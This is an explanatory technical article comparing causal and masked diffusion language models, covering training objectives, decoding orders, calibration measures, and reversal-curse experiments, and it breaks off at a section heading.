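# Does generation order affect honesty and calibration in language models?

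## How causal and masked models learn, write and express confidence

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes by choosing probable ones. Most language models are causal. They learn to predict each token from the tokens before it, and they write from left to right. Masked diffusion models, or masked models, learn to restore randomly hidden tokens in a text from the tokens still visible on both sides. To write, a masked model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks and fills it in over several steps, not necessarily from left to right.

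The order in which a model predicts tokens could affect its honesty in two ways. A model trained only to predict forwards may fail to retrieve a fact when a question reverses the order in which it learned that fact. Prediction order could also affect the model's confidence in an answer, which comes from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, because each probability depends on the input the model already had when it chose that token. Both ideas are hard to test because two downloadable models rarely differ in order alone. They usually also differ in training objective (the prediction task whose error training reduces), decoding order (the order in which the finished model fixes the tokens of its answer), training data and overall ability.

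By late 2026 masked models had grown large but were still not common. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) scaled them to 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (DiffusionGemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2026) still describes causal models as dominant. In *Introducing Mercury 2.5*, Inception reports that thousands of developers use its commercial diffusion models. Those developers may not be using masked models, however, because diffusion can also work with random tokens in place of blanks, as it does in DiffusionGemma.

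### One text, many orders

The probability of a whole text is a product of smaller probabilities. For a text with the tokens $x_1$ to $x_L$, the chain rule gives

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_L)=\prod_{i=1}^{L}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

that is, the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on to the end. Causal models follow this left-to-right version, but the rule holds for any order. One could start with the last token and work backwards, or jump about, and as long as each factor takes account of the tokens already predicted, the product comes out the same.

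In a made-up language with only four texts, "red wine" has probability 0.45, "blue sky" 0.35, "red sky" 0.15 and "blue wine" 0.05. From left to right, the probability of "red sky" is the probability of "red" as the first word (0.60) times the probability of "sky" after "red" (0.25), which is 0.15. From right to left, it is the probability of "sky" as the last word (0.50) times the probability of "red" before "sky" (0.30), which is also 0.15.

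A trained network need not obey this. A masked model computes the factors in separate passes, and nothing in the network forces them to agree. It could put 0.40 on "red" before "sky", and so give the text a probability of 0.20 in one direction and 0.15 in the other. A causal model cannot contradict itself in this way, since it has only the left-to-right factors. What it lacks is a direct answer to the backward question. To find the probability of "red" given that the second word is "sky", one has to weigh every possible first word against the others:

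$$p(\text{red}\mid\text{sky})=\frac{0.60\times0.25}{0.60\times0.25+0.40\times0.875}=0.30.$$

The sum is easy to compute with two candidate words. A real vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens, and names often span several of them, so the sum has an enormous number of terms, and ordinary left-to-right writing never computes it. This gap between what the forward probabilities imply and what the model can readily produce is relevant to the reversal curse, the failure to answer "B is whom?" after learning "A is B".

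### What each objective trains

Both objectives charge the model for a prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the right token. The charge is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and grows without limit as that probability shrinks. The causal loss adds up the charges for every token, each predicted from its true predecessors:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{causal}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p_\theta(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right].$$

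Here $\theta$ denotes the parameters and $\mathbb{E}_x$ the average over training texts. During training, the model always receives the true earlier tokens, even where it would have predicted different ones, as Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Discrete Diffusion Models*.

The masked loss takes one more ingredient, a masking rate $t$. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained their masked model LLaDA in this way. For each text, the program draws $t$ at random between 0 and 1 and hides each token independently with probability $t$. One pass of the network then predicts all the hidden tokens together. The loss counts only those tokens and multiplies their charges by $1/t$:

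$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{masked}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{t,x,\tilde{x}}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}[\tilde{x}_i=\mathrm{M}]\,\log p_\theta(x_i\mid\tilde{x})\right].$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the text with its blanks, M marks a blank, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 at a blank and 0 elsewhere. The weight $1/t$ compensates for the varying number of blanks. At $t=0.1$, only about a tenth of the tokens are predicted, so each of those counts ten times. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) interprets the formula this way. Averaged over many draws, every token counts once, as in the causal loss.

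If each word in "Canberra is Australia's capital" is one token, the causal objective trains the same four predictions every time the sentence appears in training, while the masked objective trains a different set each time. The lower half of the table shows three possible draws.

| Objective | What the network receives | What it must predict |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | (nothing) | Canberra |
| Causal | Canberra | is |
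| Causal | Canberra is | Australia's |
| Causal | Canberra is Australia's | capital |
| Masked, t = 0.25 | \_\_\_ is Australia's capital | Canberra (weight 4) |
| Masked, t = 0.5 | \_\_\_ is Australia's \_\_\_ | Canberra, capital (weight 2 each) |
| Masked, t = 0.8 | \_\_\_ \_\_\_ \_\_\_ capital | Canberra, is, Australia's (weight 1.25 each) |

Only masked training includes predicting "Canberra" from the rest of the sentence. Any of the four words can be the target, and each of the other three can be visible or hidden, so masked training involves 4 × 8 = 32 different predictions, compared with 4 in causal training.

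The average over $t$ also fixes how much weight each of the 32 receives. For a given target, a particular context with $k$ of the other three words visible gets the weight

$$\int_0^1 (1-t)^k\,t^{\,3-k}\,dt=\frac{k!\,(3-k)!}{4!}.$$

That is 1/4 for the empty context, 1/4 for the full one and 1/12 for each of the six in between. These are the chances of meeting each context if the model predicted the four words in a random order. More generally, Nie and colleagues point to a proof that the masked loss equals the average loss over all possible orders. Masked training therefore gives the left-to-right order no more weight than any other. In the Canberra sentence, the four causal predictions together carry one sixth of the total weight, and in longer texts their share is tiny.

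A masked model must spread what it learns over far more kinds of question than a causal model. Each masked pass also yields predictions for, on average, only half of the tokens it processes, as *LLaDA MoE v2* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes. The two losses are hard to compare because the causal loss measures the probability that the model gives to a text, whereas the masked loss is an upper bound on the corresponding quantity. A higher masked loss therefore need not mean a worse model.

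The networks also differ slightly, in that only the causal network blocks input from later positions. Not all masked models use the plain weight $1/t$. *Dream 7B* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a weight that depends on the surroundings of each blank, so a blank with many visible tokens nearby counts for more than an isolated one. The plain weight is still in use, for example in Zhu and colleagues' model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active for any one token.

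After this first stage, developers usually fine-tune a model on pairs of prompts and good answers. For a masked model, the training method hardly changes, except that the program now hides tokens only in the answer.

### How the two kinds of model write

A causal model writes one token at a time. It takes the prompt, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and picks either the most probable token or a random one drawn in proportion to the probabilities. It then appends that token and repeats the process with the longer text, so an answer of 100 tokens takes 100 passes. The model never changes a token it has already written, so a wrong early token becomes part of the input for every later one.

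LLaDA's procedure has four parts:

1. Place a fixed number of blanks after the prompt, as many as the answer may need.
2. Run the network once. It gives probabilities for every blank, and the most probable token at each becomes a provisional guess.
3. Fix some of the guesses and turn the others back into blanks.
4. Return to the second part until no blanks remain.

Each round of guessing and fixing is called a denoising step. With eight blanks and four steps, the model fixes two tokens in each step and discards six guesses in the first, four in the second and two in the third. Nie and colleagues call this discarding "remasking". In a stronger sense, remasking means hiding a token that the model has already fixed, so that a later step can change it. This is the sense that matters for repairing errors, but standard masked decoding does not do it. In *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language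 Models* (Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2024), a fixed token never changes. Yuan and colleagues credit diffusion models in general with correcting early mistakes, but a masked model needs an additional procedure to do so.

The choice of which guesses to keep is what sets the decoding order. In theory it should be random, because training hides tokens at random. In practice Nie and colleagues found a more selective rule useful: keep the guesses with the highest probability and discard the rest. Dream-7B, the model of Ye and colleagues, has a setting that looks at the entropy of each position instead, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over the vocabulary:

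$$H=-\sum_{v}p(v)\log_2 p(v).$$

The entropy rule fixes the position with the lowest entropy first. It often agrees with the confidence rule, but not always. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to each of two tokens at one blank, and at another gives 0.6 to one token and 0.01 to each of forty others. The confidence rule starts with the second blank, because 0.6 exceeds 0.5. The entropy rule starts with the first, because its entropy is 1 bit against about 3.1, even though its two candidates are equally likely.

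A third variant divides the answer into blocks, completes them from left to right and applies one of these rules inside each block. Nie and colleagues used it for the fine-tuned LLaDA because the confidence rule alone filled the answers with end-of-text markers, which had appeared very often as padding during fine-tuning. So the "free" order of a masked model is often free only within a block of, say, 32 tokens.

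The number of tokens a model fixes per step can also produce falsehoods, whatever their order. Within one step, the network predicts each blank without taking into account the words being drawn for the others. In the language of four texts, a model with two blanks correctly gives 0.40 to "blue" and 0.50 to "wine". If it draws both words in the same step, "blue wine" appears with probability 0.20, four times its true rate of 0.05. Drawing one word and running the network again before drawing the other would restore the right rate. If the two words were a name and a date, the mismatched pair would be a false statement that the model might never have produced one token at a time. The DiffusionGemma Team describes the same trade-off for its own model and attributes occasional local inconsistencies to it.

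A masked model thus lets an experimenter separate the effects of decoding from those of training, which a causal model ties together. The experimenter can keep the weights fixed and decode in random order, by confidence, by entropy or strictly from left to right (using blocks of one token), with one or many tokens per step. A difference between two such runs cannot come from the training objective or the data. A masked model that writes from left to right, one token at a time, can also be compared with a causal model, which has the same decoding order but different training. Published tests vary a good deal in the number of tokens they decode per step. *Remask, Don't Replace* (2026) decodes Dream-7B with 256 steps for 256 tokens, or one token per step, while Nie and colleagues used 256 steps for 512 tokens, an average of two per step, to compare LLaDA's decoding rules.

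### Two recurring pairs of models

Most comparisons of full-sized models use the same two pairs. The first is LLaDA-8B (from Renmin University of China and Ant Group) and Meta's Llama 3 8B. The second is Dream-7B (from the University of Hong Kong and Huawei) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Nie and colleagues and Ye and colleagues agree on how much training data each of the two causal models used.

| Model | Type | Starting point | Training tokens | Fine-tuning of the chat version |
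|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | masked | random weights | 2.3 trillion | 4.5 million pairs |
| Llama 3 8B | causal | random weights | 15 trillion | pairs, then reinforcement learning |
| Dream-7B | masked | weights of Qwen2.5-7B | 0.58 trillion, on top of Qwen's 18 trillion | 1.8 million pairs |
| Qwen2.5-7B | causal | random weights | 18 trillion | about 1 million pairs, then reinforcement learning |

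LLaDA and Llama are close in size, with about 8 billion parameters and 32 layers each, but Llama's developers used a different dataset with more than six times as many tokens. Masked training makes a prediction for only half the tokens on average, so LLaDA's 2.3 trillion tokens yield roughly 1.15 trillion predictions, a thirteenth of Llama's 15 trillion. If LLaDA lacks a fact that Llama states correctly, its fewer training predictions are at least as good an explanation as generation order.

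Dream and Qwen are much better matched in knowledge than the first pair, but they are a much weaker test of what masked training does from the start, because Dream began as Qwen. Ye and colleagues present Dream's 0.58 trillion tokens as a quarter of LLaDA's budget, but that counts only the masked training. Dream also started with whatever Qwen had learned from 18 trillion tokens, and Ye and colleagues tuned the learning rate to avoid erasing that left-to-right knowledge. They also kept Qwen's method of using the network's output at one position to predict the token at the next. If both pairs show the same difference, that is better evidence than either alone, since an imbalance in data could explain the difference in the first pair but could hardly explain the one between Dream and Qwen.

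Neither pair controls for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training strengthens those that score well. The chat versions of Llama and Qwen went through it, but LLaDA and Dream did not. This is a serious gap for questions about confidence. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists such training among the things that distort a model's token probabilities, and argues that scoring answers only as right or wrong rewards guessing over admitting doubt. A causal chat model might be overconfident solely because of this training. Comparing the base versions, before any fine-tuning, avoids the problem where the test allows it.

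### Honesty, confidence and calibration

Honesty, as a measurable property of a language model, is the match between the model's statements, including the confidence they express, and what it holds to be true. This definition does not imply intent, and honesty differs from accuracy. A model that learned an error from its training data and repeats it confidently is wrong but honest by this definition. A model that assigns a date a probability of 30% but states it without qualification misrepresents its own uncertainty, even if the date is right. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Hu and colleagues treat hallucination as a common symptom of a model's expressed confidence failing to track whether its claims are correct.

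A model can express confidence in words ("I am 90% sure") or through its token probabilities, and these can differ. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which a model is told that a coin lands heads 70% of the time, repeats the figure correctly, and then simulates tosses that land heads at a different rate. Token confidence is the probability that a model assigned to a token it has written, and it is available for both causal and masked models. Averaging it over an answer gives a confidence score for the whole answer. This measure is rough, partly because the same answer can be worded in several ways, which splits the probability among them.

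A masked model can also look more or less confident in the same answer depending on how it decodes the text, whether or not the answer is true. By the chain rule, the product of the token probabilities should be the same in every order, but their average can differ even in a perfectly consistent model. Suppose the words in "Red sky" have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.25 when decoded from left to right, for an average of 0.425, and 0.50 and 0.30 from right to left, for an average of 0.40. If the model fixes both words in one step, it records 0.60 and 0.50, because it predicts each word without the other as input. The average rises to 0.55 and the product to 0.30, which is double the true probability of the text.

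Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers that a calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right. The usual score is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts $N$ answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{accuracy}(b)-\mathrm{confidence}(b)\bigr|.$$

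Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. A second score, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), depends on how answers rank by confidence, not on the level of confidence. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every correct answer ranks above every wrong one.

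Ten answers are enough to show how the two scores differ. Suppose a model gives five answers with 94.1% confidence and gets four right, and gives five with 69.2% confidence and gets three right.

| Answers | Right | Confidence at first | Confidence after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 (80%) | 94.1% | 80% |
| 5 | 3 (60%) | 69.2% | 60% |

The gaps are 14.1 and 9.2 percentage points, so the ECE is about 0.12. The AUROC compares each of the seven right answers with each of the three wrong ones, which makes 21 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 8 pairs, the wrong answer does in 3, and the two tie in 10. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (8 + 5)/21, or about 0.62.

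The standard repair is temperature scaling. It divides the model's raw scores by a number $T$ before they become probabilities, and a $T$ above 1 pulls extreme confidence back towards the middle. For a single confidence $c$ per answer, the rule acts on the odds:

$$\frac{c'}{1-c'}=\left(\frac{c}{1-c}\right)^{1/T}.$$

With $T=2$, odds of 16 to 1 become 4 to 1, and odds of 2.25 to 1 become 1.5 to 1, which are the 80% and 60% in the last column. The ECE falls to zero. The AUROC stays at 0.62 because rescaling doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence. In practice, one picks $T$ on a separate set of questions with known answers, and the fit is never this exact.

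Temperature scaling is guaranteed to preserve the ranking only when it acts on one number per answer. It can change the ranking when it is applied to the whole vocabulary at each token. In the earlier example of two blanks that the decoding rules ordered differently, one blank has 0.6 on its best token and the rest spread evenly over forty others. At $T=2$ that 0.6 drops to about 0.16, while the blank split evenly between two tokens stays at 0.5 and now ranks higher.

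A poor ECE is therefore often easy to fix if someone has labelled answers to fit $T$ on. A poor AUROC is harder to fix because the confidence lacks the information needed to separate right answers from wrong ones. If the model had given all ten answers a confidence of 70%, its ECE would have been zero even before fitting $T$, since seven of the ten were right, but its AUROC would have been 0.5. Its confidence would have been correct on average but would not have helped a user find the three wrong answers.

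## Small models trained on the same facts with different objectives

Smaller experiments avoid the mismatch in training data between LLaDA and Llama. Researchers choose a set of facts, often invented ones, train several models on them with different objectives, and compare which questions each model can answer. Most of this work started from a failure of causal models.

### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned causal models on short sentences about fictitious people. The name came first in 30 of the facts, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and the description came first in another 30. A further 30 appeared in both orders, so the models could learn that such facts are reversible. Each fact came in many paraphrases, and the test questions used new wordings. The largest model, GPT-3 with 175 billion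 parameters, answered correctly only when the question followed the order of the training sentence.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

After learning a fact with the name first, the models gave the correct name no more probability than a random one when prompted with the description, so their zero scores were not near misses. The same pattern appeared in smaller versions of GPT-3, in a Llama model, and with a much larger dataset. A model can reverse a fact that is in its prompt, so the failure concerns facts stored in the parameters during training. Berglund and colleagues suggest that a training step on "A is B" makes B more likely after A, and that this step does not depend on whether the model will later have to predict A from B.

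They also found the asymmetry in real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This evidence is less direct because they did not know in which order GPT-4's training texts mentioned the two people.

Failures of this kind can produce false statements. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, asked GPT-4 which line of the US anthem follows "Gave proof through the night that our flag was still there", and it answered correctly. They then asked which line comes before "O say does that star-spangled banner yet wave". The answer is the line quoted in the first question, but GPT-4 gave a different one, without any sign of doubt. Such cases make honesty harder to define, because the evidence here for what GPT-4 "holds to be true" depends on the direction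 of the question.

### From reversal to factorization

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, describe the problem in terms of the chain rule, which gives one factorization of a text's probability for each order of its tokens. Let $\sigma_0$ be the order used in training and $\sigma$ some other order. A model $p_\theta$ suffers from the factorization curse if

$$\prod_t p_\theta(x_{\sigma(t)}\mid x_{\sigma(<t)})\neq\prod_t p_\theta(x_{\sigma_0(t)}\mid x_{\sigma_0(<t)}),$$

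where $x_{\sigma(t)}$ is the token that comes $t$-th in the order $\sigma$ and $x_{\sigma(<t)}$ are the tokens before it in that order. Taken literally, the definition covers even a tiny mismatch, so almost every trained network would qualify. The case of interest is a model that is close to perfect in its training order and poor in another.

Two tokens are enough to show how this can happen. The two losses are

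$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{causal}}=-\log p(x_1)-\log p(x_2\mid x_1),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{masked}}=-\tfrac12\bigl[\log p(x_1)+\log p(x_2)+\log p(x_2\mid x_1)+\log p(x_1\mid x_2)\bigr].$$

Suppose the training data consist of ten equally common two-token texts that share no tokens. A causal model minimizes its loss by giving each first token a probability of 1/10 and the correct second token a probability of 1. These probabilities imply that each second token also identifies its first token with certainty. But the causal loss does not include $p(x_1\mid x_2)$, so training does not penalize wrong answers when the network receives the second token and has to produce the first. The masked loss does include that term. When Kitouni and colleagues trained both kinds of model on two-token data, the masked model reached 100% in both directions, while the causal model performed poorly in the backward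 direction.

A real backward question differs from the original statement in its wording as well as its order. For example, "What is the capital of France?" contains the word "what", which "Paris is the capital of France" does not. Kitouni and colleagues assume that such differences matter little. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) looks inside the network for the reason these models reduce the curse.

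### Keys, relations and biographies

Kitouni and colleagues compared four main ways of training:

- ordinary causal training
- causal training on each text plus a copy with its tokens in reverse order
- masked training at a fixed rate, as in BERT, an older network built to analyse text more than to write it
- masked training at a variable rate, as in LLaDA.

All the models wrote their answers from left to right, so decoding order cannot explain the differences between them.

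The simplest test used pairs of made-up keys and values, each a short string of tokens that occurred in no other pair. For a forward question, the models received the key and had to produce the value, and for a backward question they did the reverse. They trained on all the pairs and some of the questions, then answered questions they had not seen. A second test used biographies of 10,000 fictional people with random details. Its forward questions were about a person's birth date, and its backward questions were about the full name of the person born on a given date.

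| Test and direction | Causal | Causal with reversed copies | Fixed-rate masking | Variable-rate masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and values, forward | 100% | 100% | 21% | 100% |
| Keys and values, backward | 0% | 0% | 22% | 100% |
| Biographies, forward | 100% | 100% | at most 8% | 100% |
| Biographies, backward | 0% | 0% | at most 8% | 68% |

Backward accuracy had reached 68% and was still rising when training stopped after 20,000 steps, long after forward accuracy had levelled off. Kitouni and colleagues suspect that backward accuracy lags because training rarely hides the name while leaving the date visible.

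A model could also pass the key-value test by treating every relation as symmetric. This shortcut would produce new falsehoods, since "Alice likes Bob" does not imply that Bob likes Alice. To check for it, Kitouni and colleagues linked three items in a chain, A ⇒ B ⇒ C, and asked what comes after B and what comes before it. If Ann is Ben's parent and Ben is Cal's, a model that ignores direction cannot tell whether Ann or Cal is Ben's child. The variable-rate model answered every question correctly in both directions. The shortcut did appear in a causal model trained on copies with the names in reverse order but no markers around the reversed text. It confused the two directions in 44% of cases and was right only about half the time. With the markers, it made no such errors.

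In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) also found no sign of the shortcut. Their models learned sentences such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" and then had to complete "glon are more dangerous than". The models never answered "femp", although they could often retrieve it from a properly reversed question.

### Why a fixed masking rate does worse

Fixed-rate masking has no preferred direction, yet it performed badly in both. Kitouni and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that a name may be longer than the usual gap. If the program hides 15% of a 20-token text, it creates three blanks, so a four-token name always keeps at least one visible token that gives away the rest. If the program decides separately for each token, it can hide all four, but this happens with probability $0.15^4$, or about once in 2,000 draws. With a variable rate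 the probability is

$$\int_0^1 t^4\,dt=\frac15.$$

Long gaps cannot be the whole explanation. At a fixed rate of 85%, all four tokens of a four-token name are blanked out in about half of all draws, yet accuracy on the key-value test was still only 27% forward and 28% backward. Kitouni and colleagues' second reason fits this result better. A model that always trains with the same share of blanks does not learn to generate text, because that share changes with every token generated. To write a four-token name from left to right, a model must predict the first token with four blanks left, the second with three, and so on down to one. Training at 85% also hides most of the clues, since a three-token clue stays fully visible only about once in 300 draws. Variable-rate training covers the whole range of shares, from few blanks to many.

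Results with fixed masking rates differ between studies. Coda-Forno and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained BERT model at the standard 15% rate, and it correctly answered 86.4% of backward questions about Berglund and colleagues' fictitious celebrities and 60.2% of those about sentences with nonsense words. BERT's earlier training may account for part of the difference from Kitouni and colleagues' results.

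In the same experiments, whether the model had to predict a name during training mattered more than the rate. Coda-Forno and colleagues repeated the training but never hid the name that came first in the sentence, so the model always saw it but never had to predict it. Backward accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets where they could run this check. When they instead never hid the name that came second, the model could no longer produce that name even on forward questions.

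### Reversing the text instead

Causal models may fail on backward questions because they never predict earlier words from later ones, but Kitouni and colleagues found that also training them on reversed text did not help. The reason is that reversing the text also reverses the tokens within each name. Suppose a tokenizer splits "Paris" into the letters P, A, R, I, S, and the training sentence is "Paris is the capital of France". To answer a question that mentions France, the model has to predict P from France before it has seen any other letter of the name. Neither version of the sentence trains that prediction. In the original, France comes after P. In the reversed copy, France comes first, but the name follows as S, I, R, A, P, so the model learns to predict P only after seeing the other four letters.

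Golovneva and colleagues therefore reversed the order of words in a sentence but kept each name intact. They compared several versions on made-up facts and set aside half of the backward statements for testing.

| Training of the causal model | 2-word names | 3-word names | 5-word names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Plus copies reversed word by word | 95.8% | 16.9% | 2.0% |
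| Plus copies with names kept intact | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Plus copies cut into random pieces of up to 3 tokens, with the pieces in reverse order | 100% | 100% | 79.2% |

Word-by-word reversal worked here for two-word names, so the failure Kitouni and colleagues found does not always occur with short names. The steep drop for longer names is consistent with their explanation. Keeping names intact requires a separate program to find them, while reversing random pieces works without one if the maximum piece length is at least the length of the names. Every version doubles the amount of training text.

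In Golovneva and colleagues' own test on biographies, a causal model trained on reversed copies with names kept intact recovered 99.0% of full names from six details about a person, but 0.0% from the birth date alone. In the reversed biography, the name comes after all the other details, so the model learns to predict it from all of them together. Variable-rate masking sometimes hides most of those details, which may explain how Kitouni and colleagues' masked model reached 68% from the date alone. But the two results are not strictly comparable, because Golovneva and colleagues' dataset described ten times as many people.

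Training on reversed copies of the text had a modest effect on real facts. Golovneva and colleagues pretrained models with 1.4 billion parameters and asked them to name a celebrity when given the celebrity's parent. Reversed copies, a small share of which kept names intact, raised accuracy to 3.6%, from 0.9% with ordinary training on the same computing budget.

Ordinary causal training on one-directional facts reliably produces the reversal curse, but later work shows that the objective alone does not make it inevitable. Kitouni and colleagues' description of the curse as an inherent failure of next-token prediction is therefore too strong. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a causal model with about 1 billion parameters on facts about 100 invented couples. They added statements with no new information,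 such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob", but none that led from Bob to Alice. Accuracy on questions such as "The wife of Bob is?" rose from near zero to about 50%. It was close to 100% when the names were single-token numbers, but only 10% for names of three tokens. The wording also mattered, since the simpler "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2026) reports that a different model design also breaks the curse, without reversed data or non-causal masking.

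### WikiReversal and the price of many orders

Invented keys and biographies are much tidier than ordinary prose, so Kitouni and colleagues built a more realistic test, WikiReversal, from Wikipedia passages in which the relations between people, places and things are labelled. They kept relations whose first member also comes first in the passage, and wrote a question in each direction. For example, one passage introduces the Italian financier Agostino Magliani as a native of Laurino. The forward question asks where Magliani was born, and the backward question asks who was born in Laurino. They removed questions with more than one possible answer. The models were trained on all the passages and 80% of the questions, then had to answer the remaining questions without seeing the passages.

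In the main version of the test, if a question was held back, so was its opposite. In a second version, the opposite question could appear in training.

| Model | Forward, main version | Backward, main version | Forward, second version | Backward, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, 100 million parameters | 14% | 4.3% | 28% | 6.2% |
| Fixed-rate masking, 100 million | 3.4% | 2.7% | 29% | 10% |
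| Variable-rate masking, 100 million | 11% | 7.9% | 66% | 46% |
| Mistral 7B (causal, pretrained, then fine-tuned) | 21% | 5.2% | 20% | 9.0% |

The variable-rate model beat Mistral on backward questions in the main version, although Mistral is about 70 times larger. Mistral scored 5.2%, and the new passages probably contributed little to that, since it scored about the same at the start of fine-tuning. But the variable-rate model did worse than the small causal model on forward questions. Each relation yields one question in each direction, so the overall score is the average of the two, which was 9.2% for the causal model and 9.5% for the variable-rate model. On real prose, masked training changed which facts the model could retrieve much more than it changed the number of facts.

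Masked training looks better in the second version, where the variable-rate model could often reverse a fact stated as a short, clean question and answer. This suggests that its main difficulty in the first version was extracting facts from long passages. Kitouni and colleagues attribute the low scores to the task's complexity and suspect that larger models would do better.

The other drawback of variable-rate training is slow learning, because it covers many more kinds of prediction. On WikiReversal, accuracy in both directions was still rising slowly after 300,000 steps. On the key-value test, the causal and variable-rate runs each took about 559 minutes on eight GPUs. The causal model reached full forward accuracy sooner but never learned the backward direction in that time.

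### Different architectures

The models in these comparisons differed in architecture as well as training objective. Kitouni and colleagues used GPT-2 for the small causal models, BERT for fixed-rate masking, and an encoder-decoder network for variable-rate masking, so architecture could have produced some of the differences in results. To address this, they also trained the encoder-decoder network with all the other objectives, and they report "consistent results" in a footnote, without figures.

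Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report figures from a similar check in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*. They used GLM, a model that can be trained either to predict the next token or to fill in a hidden stretch of text with both sides visible. They fine-tuned two copies of the same pretrained GLM, one with each objective, on Berglund and colleagues' facts about fictitious people.

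| Model | Objective in fine-tuning | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM, 2 billion parameters | next token | 69.3% | 0% |
| GLM, 2 billion parameters | filling gaps | 72.0% | 88.0% |
| GLM, 10 billion parameters | next token | 72.0% | 0% |
| GLM, 10 billion parameters | filling gaps | 63.3% | 74.0% |

The backward scores are higher than the forward ones because a backward answer is a short name and a forward answer is a long description. Both models in each pair have the same architecture, starting weights and facts, so the jump from 0% must come from how the model trained on the new facts. GLM writes the missing stretch from left to right, so its objective is not quite masked diffusion. GLM was also trained to fill gaps throughout its pretraining, which may have made it easier to learn reversible facts from so few examples.

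## Same data and architecture, different token order

The effect of token order is easiest to isolate in causal models, because one can rearrange the tokens of every text before training and keep everything else the same, including the network and the next-token objective. The network then learns to predict each token from those before it in the new order. By the chain rule, a model that had learned its data perfectly would give a text the same probability after any such rearrangement, so any difference comes from how networks learn.

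### Forward, backward and shuffled training

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, trained 27 versions of GPT-2, a causal model, on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers. They trained one for each combination of three model sizes, three token orders (forward, backward and shuffled) and three random starting points. The shuffle rearranged about a thousand positions in the same way for every text.

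They compared the models by perplexity, which for a text of $L$ tokens is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=p(x_1,\dots,x_L)^{-1/L}.$$

Lower perplexity is better. In the earlier four-text language, "red sky" has probability 0.15, so its perplexity is about 2.6 in either order. Luo and colleagues argue that several earlier studies accidentally broke this equality. Some studies left out the marker that opens a text. Without it, a forward model doesn't predict the first token and a backward model doesn't predict the last, so their scores cover different tokens. Other studies built a new tokenizer for the reversed text, and it split the words differently.

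With both problems fixed, forward models still had the lowest perplexity. The table gives the average gap between two models on 9,413 held-out texts, divided by the standard deviation of that gap across texts. The last column compares forward models that differ only in their random starting point.

| Parameters | Backward against forward | Shuffled against forward | Forward against forward |
|---|---|---|---|
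| 124 million | 0.19 | 2.38 | 0.31 |
| 355 million | 0.42 | 2.06 | 0.04 |
| 774 million | 0.67 | 2.15 | 0.14 |

At the smallest model size, reversing the text mattered less than changing the random start. At the largest, it mattered almost five times as much as changing the random start, so the forward advantage there is unlikely to be chance. Shuffling had a much larger effect than reversing at every size.

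Luo and colleagues attribute the differences to attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token contributes to a prediction. Forward and backward models gave most weight to nearby tokens and to those at the far end of the input. In shuffled text, the nearest tokens in the input usually come from distant parts of the paper, and models trained on it spread their attention more widely. This evidence is correlational, since the experiment did not alter attention directly to see whether perplexity changed. The result for shuffled text is also weak evidence about masked models, because a masked network receives each visible token at its true position, so neighbouring words stay neighbours whatever order the model fills them in.

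Despite the forward models' small advantage in perplexity, forward and backward models did about equally well on BrainBench, a test of neuroscience knowledge. Both matched or exceeded human experts. The test consists of 200 abstracts, each paired with a version in which experts have changed the result. The version with the lower perplexity counts as the model's answer.

### Answering multiple-choice questions from right to left

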